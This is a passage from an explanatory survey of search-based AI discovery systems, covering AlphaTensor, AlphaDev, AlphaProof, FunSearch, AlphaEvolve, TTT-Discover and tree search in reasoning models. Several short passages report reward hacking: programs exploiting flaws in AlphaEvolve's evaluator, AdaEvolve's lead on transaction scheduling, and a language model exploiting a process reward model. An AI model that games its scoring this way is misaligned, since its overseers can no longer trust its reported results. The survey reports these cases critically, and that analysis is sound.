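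AlphaTensor loses one point per move. If it reaches the move limit before finishing, it also loses points equal to an upper bound on the number of moves it still needed. Most matrix sizes of interest allow more than 10¹² moves at each turn, so the network proposes a sample of moves and the tree search considers only those.

AlphaTensor plays a single-player game and has no equal opponent to learn from, so its developers needed other practice material. Because a tensor is easy to build from simple pieces but hard to break into them, they assembled 5 million tensors from random pieces and trained the network to recover the pieces. They also rewrote each target tensor in about 100,000 equivalent forms. AlphaTensor had to solve only one of these, because a solution to any form can be converted into a solution to the original.

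AlphaTensor's best-known result is in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The previous best was 49 (7²), from applying Strassen's method twice, and had stood for 50 years. The new scheme does not work for ordinary numbers. For those, AlphaTensor found over 14,000 different 4×4 schemes with 49 multiplications and none with fewer, but it reduced the multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

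### Which records have fallen

AlphaTensor also lowered the modulo-2 record for 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96. That record lasted only days. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂^{5×5}*, reached 95 in the same month by starting from AlphaTensor's own scheme and rewriting it. The basic step in the method they went on to develop, a *flip*, changes two pieces that share a list and leaves their sum the same:

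u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗v⊗(w + w′) + u⊗(v′ − v)⊗w′

A move with the three lists u, v and w subtracts the piece u⊗v⊗w. If a flip turns one of the lists into all zeros, that piece disappears and the method needs one fewer multiplication. Kauers and Moosbauer also started from the standard method for 4×4 matrices, which uses 64 multiplications, and reached a scheme with 47 that differs from AlphaTensor's.

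A search by flips needs no neural network, and each step takes very little computation. The program described in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) takes over a billion steps a second on one graphics processor. It found a way to multiply 7×7 matrices modulo 2 with 245 multiplications, three fewer than the previous record. The current modulo-2 records for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices all come from searches of this kind. For 4×4 matrices, Medley and colleagues still treat 47 multiplications as the record, which their program matches. For other shapes, *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) improved about thirty results, and *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reports improvements for 207.

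Two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers can now be multiplied using 48 multiplications. DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve first reached 48 using complex numbers, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for them. The version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) works wherever it is possible to divide by 2, which excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 equals 0.

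AlphaTensor could not have found a scheme with halves, because its developers allowed only whole numbers, such as those from −2 to 2, in u, v and w. A scheme with whole numbers works in every number system, but the restriction also kept AlphaTensor from another record. AlphaTensor needed 15 multiplications for the product of a general 3×3 matrix and a skew-symmetric one (whose entries change sign when reflected in the diagonal). Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search*, needed only 14, with a scheme that requires halves. Fawzi and colleagues had named the fixed list of numbers as a limitation.

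The exact score that AlphaTensor first used remains useful to later methods because anyone can check a proposed scheme by multiplying it out. A method that needs less computation could therefore start from AlphaTensor's solution and improve it without having to trust AlphaTensor.

### AlphaDev and the sorting routines

If the goal is speed, the number of multiplications is a proxy objective. When Fawzi and colleagues added measured running time to the score, AlphaTensor found schemes that used more additions than Strassen's but ran faster on a particular chip. The same schemes did less well on a different chip.

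The goal of AlphaDev was speed from the start. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it to write short sorting programs in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Each move adds one instruction, such as copying a number from memory. The score depends on whether the program sorts its test inputs correctly, and on its length or measured speed.

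| Numbers to sort | AlphaDev, instructions | Best human program, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 42 | 46 |

Part of the saving comes from dropping one instruction. One stage of a standard sorting program calculates the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier stage has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the program only needs to find the smaller of A and B. The new routines entered LLVM's standard C++ library, which several million people and organisations use. They sort five numbers up to 70% faster, but lists of more than 250,000 numbers only about 1.7% faster.

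The novelty of the routines is debatable. Dropping a redundant instruction from a well-known program is a modest discovery, and it may not have needed AlphaZero's method. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that help. This search failed when it started from nothing, but when it started from a near-optimal human program, it matched AlphaDev's program lengths for three, four and five numbers and used less computation.

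AlphaDev has a stronger claim for programs that handle lists of varying length. Its programs organised the work differently and were faster than those found by the random search, even when that search had a good starting point. Program length does not predict speed well here. AlphaDev's shortest program for up to five numbers has 63 instructions, compared with 115 in the human one, but the program it found when scored on measured time was only about 6% faster than the human one.

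The checks also vary in strength. Three numbers can be ordered in only a few ways, so AlphaDev can test a program that sorts them on every ordering. For a routine that decodes stored data, the developers used 80 test cases, which cannot rule out errors on other inputs.

### AlphaProof: proof steps as moves

A mathematical proof often has to cover infinitely many cases, so testing individual cases is not enough. AlphaProof gets its exact score from Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs that a computer can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof works.

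A move in AlphaProof is a *tactic*, a line of text that makes Lean carry out one proof step. Suppose the goal is to show that, for any whole number n, there is a prime larger than n. One tactic is `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which gives the name p to the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The prover can then split the goal in two and show that p is prime and that p is larger than n. Lean rejects any tactic that fails, and Lean's *kernel*, a small core program, checks the finished proof.

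AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it applies, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts towards the score. Branches of 3 and 10 steps therefore score −10, while branches of 6 and 7 steps score −7, so AlphaProof is rewarded for dividing a problem evenly.

A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The tree search uses AlphaZero's selection rule with some changes. There is no complete list of possible tactics, so the program samples a few, then samples more in states it visits often. Where a goal has split into parts, the search goes to the one that looks hardest, because work on the others is wasted if any part cannot be proved. There is no opponent, so the search never has to commit to a move and keeps growing one tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

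### Eighty million practice problems

A theorem prover needs a large supply of statements to prove, whereas every game of Go starts from an empty board. The network first learned from a large body of computer code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 human-written proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Far too few problems had been written in Lean for the main training.

The developers therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task known as *auto-formalisation*. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start the training. The model then turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

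A bad translation does little harm, because it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The program that assigned problems favoured those AlphaProof solved on only some attempts, which kept the difficulty near AlphaProof's level, as an equal opponent does in Go. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (days of computing on one of Google's processors) and the main training about 80,000.

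### Training on the problem itself

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof resumes training after receiving the problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then repeats its training loop on these variants and the target until it proves the target. Hubert and colleagues call this *test-time reinforcement learning*.

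They tested it on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The IMO set left out geometry.

| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
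| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The configuration in the last row used a thousand times as much computation as 12 hours of search and solved about 15 percentage points more of the IMO problems. The gains varied by subject. With test-time training, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the problems in algebra and number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

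### The 2024 Olympiad

The developers froze AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO and gave it the new problems when they came out. It solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. It failed on the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, because Lean's library lacked much of the geometry needed to state such questions. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Two independent judges, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave full marks to each of AlphaProof's three solutions.

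Each of those solutions took two to three days of test-time training, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Experts also translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges accepted this because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the problems once they were stated formally. But the translation was not trivial, and the experts' first attempts at problem 5 failed for a whole day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly handled the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

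Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all functions such that…". For these, Gemini produced 500 candidate answers and AlphaProof tried to disprove them, spending up to ten minutes on each. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

By April 2026, Chen and Jiang's textbook was presenting this division of labour as a general way of working, in which a language model translates the statement into Lean and suggests proof steps, and Lean checks them. Reasoning models that write their proofs in ordinary language skip the translation, but Lean's kernel can't check those proofs.

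### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks proofs strictly, but AlphaProof's developers still had to add a safeguard. During a search, AlphaProof's software uses a private placeholder to treat some goals as finished while it works on others. A proof that relied on the placeholder would be invalid, so the developers ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirmed that it used only Lean's three accepted axioms.

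Chen and Jiang credit formal verification with "absolute reliability". That fairly describes how Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but Lean cannot check whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, the claim that x − y is never negative is false for integers. If the translator declares x and y to be *natural numbers* (0, 1, 2 and so on), however, Lean will accept a proof, because it defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. The formal statement is a proxy objective, and a prover can satisfy it perfectly without answering the intended question.

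Such errors are common. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, Lean experts judged AlphaProof's automatic translator on 50 representative IMO problems, with one attempt at each. It got 60% right overall, 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues also found faulty translations by people in two public test sets, miniF2F and PutnamBench. Some statements in miniF2F were false, and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program can prove such a statement without doing any of the intended mathematics.

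AlphaProof can help catch mistranslations by trying to prove that two versions of a statement are equivalent. Its developers used this check to improve the translator, but it needs a correct translation for comparison, and a new problem doesn't have one yet. A quick attempt to disprove the translation will expose some errors, but it will miss a mistranslation that is true but easier than the intended problem. A mathematician can rely on Lean's kernel to check a proof of any length, but someone still has to read the Lean statement and the definitions it uses.

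## Searching for programs with language models

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a purpose-built game with its own list of moves. A language model that can write code makes the moves easier to define, because any edit to an ordinary program can serve as one. People still have to supply the evaluator. DeepMind built two systems on this idea, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025.

### The FunSearch loop

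*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) tested FunSearch on the *cap set problem*. The task is to collect as many lists of n numbers as possible, using only 0, 1 and 2, so that no three lists add up to zero in every position, with addition modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0. For n = 2, the lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a valid set. Including (0,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) add up to (0,3). Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to n = 6.

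The researchers wrote most of the program by hand. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority list that does not break the rule. FunSearch wrote only the function that sets the priorities. The starting version gave every list the same priority. If ties go to the list that comes first in numerical order, this collects exactly the lists made of 0s and 1s, of which there are 256 for n = 8. FunSearch found a priority function that collects 512, more than anyone had found before.

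Each round has four steps:

1. FunSearch picks two programs from its store, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and adds the opening line of version 2 for the language model to complete.
3. The evaluator runs the new program within limits on time and memory, and scores what it produces.
4. If the program works, FunSearch stores it with its score.

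FunSearch generated about a million programs this way. The language model never changed, so everything the system learned was in its stored programs. Most suggestions can be useless without harming the result, because the evaluator rejects them or ranks them below better programs.

People can also learn from the programs. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with n from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then noticed that the winning program treated the 12 positions as four groups of three and handled each group symmetrically. They used this symmetry to construct larger sets, which gave the largest improvement to the bound in 20 years.

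### Islands and diversity archives

FunSearch divides its programs into *islands*, separate populations that develop independently. This gives weak ideas time to improve and keeps the store from filling with variations on one idea, as it soon would if FunSearch always rewrote its best program. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

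AlphaEvolve combines islands with a method based on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs by their characteristics and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. Suppose the archive has one place for programs under 20 lines and another for longer ones. It keeps a 10-line program that scores 90 and a 60-line program that scores 80, but drops a 12-line program that scores 85. The 60-line program may contain an idea that improves later programs.

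### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can rewrite | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Programs generated | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
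| Effect of a better language model | None observed | Better results |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

A user marks the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The language model receives earlier programs, their scores, and any background the user supplies, such as equations or research papers. It returns a list of edits, each giving the lines to find and the lines to replace them with. In the experiments, the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash produced most of the ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced occasional better ones.

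AlphaEvolve needs far fewer programs, so it can spend around 100 hours of computation scoring each one. It saves time by running easy tests first and dropping programs that do badly on them.

### Matrix multiplication and data centres

AlphaEvolve searched for new ways of multiplying matrices by rewriting a standard optimisation program, which gradually adjusts the numbers in a scheme until the scheme is nearly correct. After 15 successive changes, the program found a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. The evaluator rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number, so the final scheme was exact. AlphaEvolve also improved the records for 13 other matrix sizes.

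Google DeepMind (2025) announced the 4×4 result as an improvement on Strassen's 1969 algorithm, which had been the best known "in this setting". The qualification is needed because methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Those methods do not work recursively on the blocks of larger matrices, but AlphaEvolve's does. Applied recursively, it multiplies two N×N matrices with work that grows roughly as N^2.79 instead of N^2.81.

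AlphaEvolve also found a formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processing power is still free, and that power then goes to waste. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processing power and a fraction m of its free memory, the formula gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose it would take half the processing power and half the memory on one machine, and 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory on another. The scores are −3 and −5.25, so the job goes to the first machine, where neither resource runs out before the other. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the score favours balanced use of the two resources.

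During the search, the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements there matched the simulator's results and showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. These are Google's own figures, but they measure the capacity it wanted to recover, not only the simulated score. The formula ranks only machines that can already run the job, so a bad formula could have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to an unsuitable machine.

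### Why programs favour structured solutions

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from graph theory to explain the advantage of searching for programs. The task is to join 50 points by as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The 1,225 possible lines give 2^1225 possible graphs. An ordinary search adds or removes one line at a time and often gets stuck at a graph that no single change can improve.

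The best graph is highly regular, so a short program can generate it. Most of the graphs where an ordinary search gets stuck are irregular, and a program might have to list their lines one by one. A search over short programs will therefore rarely produce these irregular graphs. Several different programs may also generate the best graph, which gives the search more than one way to find it.

The disadvantage is that one call to a language model takes far more computation than adding a line to a graph. Georgiev and colleagues deal with this in *search mode*, where AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for a solution. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and can try millions of constructions without calling the language model again. Its score is that of the best construction it finds.

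Each new program starts from the best construction so far and has to improve it. Early in a run, successful programs tend to explore broadly, and later ones make small refinements. The final solution may come from a long chain of specialised programs that is hard to interpret, but anyone can check the solution.

In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size of a problem. The evaluator tests the program on many sizes, because one that does well on all of them may have captured a general pattern.

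One such problem concerns *Kakeya sets*. Take a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime and lines that leave one side re-enter at the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

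points. With p = 13, this is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, proved the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean. The improvement was small, since the two largest terms were already known. For the sets AlphaEvolve found in four and five dimensions, the mathematicians had to check Deep Think's proofs by hand.

### Results on 67 problems

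Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and report the results for all of them, including those they attempted only briefly. It matched the best known result on most, improved on it in several cases, and fell short on others. Novikov and colleagues report that, on an earlier set of more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the record on about 75% and beat it on about 20%, which leaves about 5% where it did worse.

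Some failures follow from how the method works. AlphaEvolve needs a score that rises gradually as a solution improves. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting touching pairs would give no credit for a near miss, so Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. AlphaEvolve also mainly produces examples. Finding a small Kakeya set proves that a set of that size exists, but does not rule out a smaller one.

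Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve does best when the solution combines standard ideas in a way nobody has had the time to find. They consider it unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight. They also had to guard against programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator.

Expert advice made a large difference. In one experiment, the researchers looked for small *Nikodym sets*, related to Kakeya sets, in a two-dimensional grid of q² points. The best known construction leaves out about q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points, far fewer when q is large. The researchers then told it that leaving out q^1.5 points was possible, but not how to do it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out on the order of q^1.5 points, and eventually matched the known result.

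The hint contained no construction, so it probably helped by ruling out approaches that could never save enough. It also came from a proven result, but on an open problem nobody can be sure what is possible, and a wrong hint might misdirect the search.

Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), however, describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the scores until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

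The choice of language model mattered less on an easy problem than on a hard one. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about one fifteenth as much per input token and one thirtieth as much per output token (a token is a short piece of text). On the first autocorrelation inequality, a problem about functions, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, which also doubled the computation for scoring, but it could still beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs with a few cheap calls mixed in, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

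### How much the evolution contributes

None of these results shows that AlphaEvolve needs its population of programs, because a good language model, a good evaluator and thousands of attempts might have been enough. Novikov and colleagues tested this on matrix multiplication and on the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The results were clearly worse when they gave the language model the same starting program every time.

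Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made a broader comparison using two much simpler methods. *Random sampling* asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. *Sequential conditioned sampling* works in rounds and shows the model some programs from the previous round, picked at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

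AlphaEvolve is not open to outside researchers, so Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and all of them used Gemini 2.5 models with the same basic prompts. The sequential method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and random sampling on four. Four of the problems show how much the results varied:

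| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

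AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so its column is only for reference. On the kissing number problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve, but all three fell short of 592, the record before AlphaEvolve. The comparison is therefore little evidence of which method would do best with a budget large enough to succeed.

The two simple methods, random sampling and sequential sampling, also both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat the specialised system AIDE six times, while random sampling matched or beat it only twice. Building on earlier programs therefore seems to help on some problems, but it is unclear whether elaborate rules for choosing those programs help too.

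The prompt and the definition of the problem had clearer effects. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result on circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three with a basic prompt. On another problem, AlphaEvolve's search had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further gain about twenty times as large.

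These experiments used small budgets, and the nine mathematical comparisons used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Gideoni and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger budgets. They cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, which spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems. Developers of new systems still report gains over older ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced another open-source program of this kind and reports better results than ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions.

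### More runs or longer runs

The method that does best at one budget may not do best at another. Suppose one method always scores 10, while another scores 8 in nine runs out of ten and 15 in the tenth. On a single run, the steady method has the higher average score, 10 to 8.7. If researchers run each method 40 times and keep only the best result, the variable method has a more than 98% chance of reaching 15.

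Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured this effect for three systems: OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. They ran each one 40 times on five tasks, with 200 rewrites per run and the same language model throughout. From the records they could calculate the expected best score for any number of runs k and any number of rewrites t:

B_k(t) = max f(x_(i,s)), for runs i = 1, …, k and rewrites s = 1, …, t

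Here f(x_(i,s)) is the score of the program that run i produced at rewrite s. The total budget is k × t, up to 8,000 rewrites.

The winner changed with the number of runs on two of the five tasks. One was Cloudcast, which involves finding a cheap way to send data to many places at once (higher scores are better):

| System | Expected score with one run | Best score in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
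| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

The best way to divide a budget varied too. Oved and colleagues calculated the best use of about 800 rewrites on PRISM, a task about scheduling work for language models. EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rewrites each, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. With the full budget available, EvoX reached its highest score with 32 runs of 60 rewrites, less than a quarter of the total, and using the rest did not improve it.

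The scores for 40 runs are uncertain because each comes from the single best of only 40 runs, and another 40 might produce a different winner. On a third task, transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's large lead came from exploiting the evaluator. The study is therefore stronger evidence against ranking systems on one or two runs than for EvoX being the best of the three.

This also limits Gideoni and colleagues' comparison, because one ShinkaEvolve run per problem is too few to establish that the simple methods are better. The same objection applies to claims based on one or a few runs that a complex system is better.

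### Training the language model on the problem

In all the systems described so far, the language model is as likely to suggest a bad idea at the end of a search as at the start, unless the prompt steers it away. AlphaZero, by contrast, trains its network on the results of its searches. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a single problem. Its method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts, adjusts the language model's weights to favour the better ones, and repeats this 50 times. A run costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, a language model with public weights.

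Ordinary reinforcement learning would maximise the average score, but here only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[ e^(βR) ]

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how strongly the highest scores count. With β = 1, a method that always scores 10 gets a value of 10. A method that scores 8 nine times in ten and 15 otherwise gets 12.7, although its average is only 8.7. Training thus favours attempts that occasionally produce something exceptional. The program adjusts β as it goes, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives too little guidance later.

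TTT-Discover chooses which earlier solution to build on with a version of AlphaZero's selection rule:

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

P(s) is higher for solutions with better scores, n(s) counts how often the program has built on solution s or its descendants, and T is the total number of such attempts. Q is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached, rather than the average result of a move as in AlphaZero, because one success is enough.

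Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts separately on a competition to write the fastest code for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Each row below is based on 25,600 attempts:

| Trains the language model | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
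| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Training alone barely helped, probably because every attempt still had to start from scratch. Building on earlier solutions gave most of the gain, and training then took the result past the human record. When the researchers trained for the average score instead, the time was 1,986, little better than with no training. The table covers one task with one run per row, so it cannot show how far these proportions hold elsewhere.

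Independent sampling from a language model already gave strong results on some mathematical problems. The aim in one problem, posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, is to lower a bound, which AlphaEvolve had reduced from 0.380927 to 0.380924. The best of 25,600 independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b gave 0.380906, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. TTT-Discover also set a new record for the first autocorrelation inequality. It did not beat AlphaEvolve's later result for the second inequality, equalled the record for packing circles, and did no better than the best human entry in another code-speed competition.

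OpenEvolve scored 0.380965 on the Erdős problem, worse than independent sampling. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that OpenEvolve's long prompts often left the language model too little room to finish its answer, so this result is weak evidence against evolutionary search.

TTT-Discover needs a score that distinguishes a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. A proof in Lean either passes or fails, so a system working on a hard theorem may make thousands of attempts without a success to learn from. AlphaProof addressed this by training on easier variants of the theorem, some of which it could prove.

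## Search and self-play in language-model reasoning

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run the search in a separate program that stores and scores the language model's suggestions. Reasoning models do much of their searching in the text they write before they answer. Like AlphaZero, they learn from their own scored attempts, but AlphaZero's tree search has been much harder to apply to language models.

### Searching at answer time

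The simplest form of search is to sample many answers to the same question from a language model and choose the most common one. Suppose the model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts. The vote selects the right answer if the wrong answers are all different, but if half of all attempts make the same mistake, it selects that mistake, and more attempts make this more certain. With a reliable checker in place of the vote, one correct attempt is enough, and ten independent attempts include at least one 99.4% of the time.

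*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, compares such methods on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that answers without reasoning at length, solved 9.3% of the problems in one attempt and 13.4% when the most common of 64 answers was taken. R1 solved 79.8% in one attempt and 86.7% with the same kind of vote. At least one of R1's 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect checker picking from those attempts would have gained only 3.3 percentage points over voting.

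When a language model makes separate attempts at a problem, the attempts cannot build on each other. A program can instead search a *tree of partial solutions*. It has the model generate several next steps, scores them, and continues from the most promising. If a branch turns out badly, the program goes back to an earlier one.

A reasoning model can do something similar within one long *chain of thought*, the working it writes before its answer. In one example from DeepSeek's training runs, the model squared both sides of an equation twice, got a fourth-degree polynomial, wrote "wait", and started again from the original equation without direction from an outside program. Its earlier working remained in its input, so the new attempt could use it. This process takes a lot of text. On a set of competition problems, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7%, while DeepSeek's R1 wrote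 roughly ten times as much.

The methods can be combined. R1 improves with voting, for example, because a long chain sometimes gets stuck in a mistaken line of reasoning that a fresh attempt may avoid.

### Why tree search transferred poorly

DeepSeek tried AlphaZero's method while developing R1. Its researchers divided answers into reasoning steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over the steps, guided by a value network. They then trained the language model and the value network on the answers the search found. *DeepSeek-R1* lists this among the project's unsuccessful attempts. Search could improve answers when the value network was trained beforehand, but the researchers could not keep improving the language model by repeating the search and training.

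Search is difficult partly because there are so many possible reasoning steps. A Go position has at most 361 legal moves, while a 256-token reasoning step has about 10⁷⁷ possible versions even if only two tokens are plausible at each point. The researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave it stuck with a solution that was better only than its near neighbours.

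Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 why AlphaZero's selection rule fits language badly. The rule relies on visit counts, but a language model will almost never produce the same continuation twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. Such counts would do little to identify the best continuation and would make a poor training target. Jang added that the rule might be too greedy, favouring thoughts that are obviously correct but do not help solve the problem.

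The other difficulty is depth, because a value network can evaluate a half-finished game of Go much more easily than a half-finished solution. The work so far may be a page of correct algebra that leads nowhere or a clumsy detour that leads to the answer. DeepSeek's researchers considered this a central obstacle, since AlphaGo had depended on a value network that kept improving.

They also tried a *process reward model*, a network that scores each reasoning step. It helped to rank finished answers, but it was hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct. Training against the network's scores also led the language model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

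These results do not rule out tree search for language, as DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge, and Jang considers the question open. He expects tree search to suit mathematics better than, say, a business negotiation, because a mathematician can often back up and compare routes. AlphaProof's tree search already works in formal mathematics, where Lean checks every step. For ordinary text, *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during training and treats each piece of 256 tokens as a move, so an answer of 16,384 tokens has at most 64 moves. In tests with longer pieces, the search was less likely to find correct solutions.

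### A language model that searches at chess

Both difficulties are much smaller in board games. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on games written as text. Given a chess position, the model can list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning with each, and write down the position that follows a move. It learned to estimate winning chances from Stockfish's evaluations.

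In *external search*, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the language model for everything else. As in MuZero, the search does not use the rules of the game. If the model produces a badly formatted position, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity so the search avoids it.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
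| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

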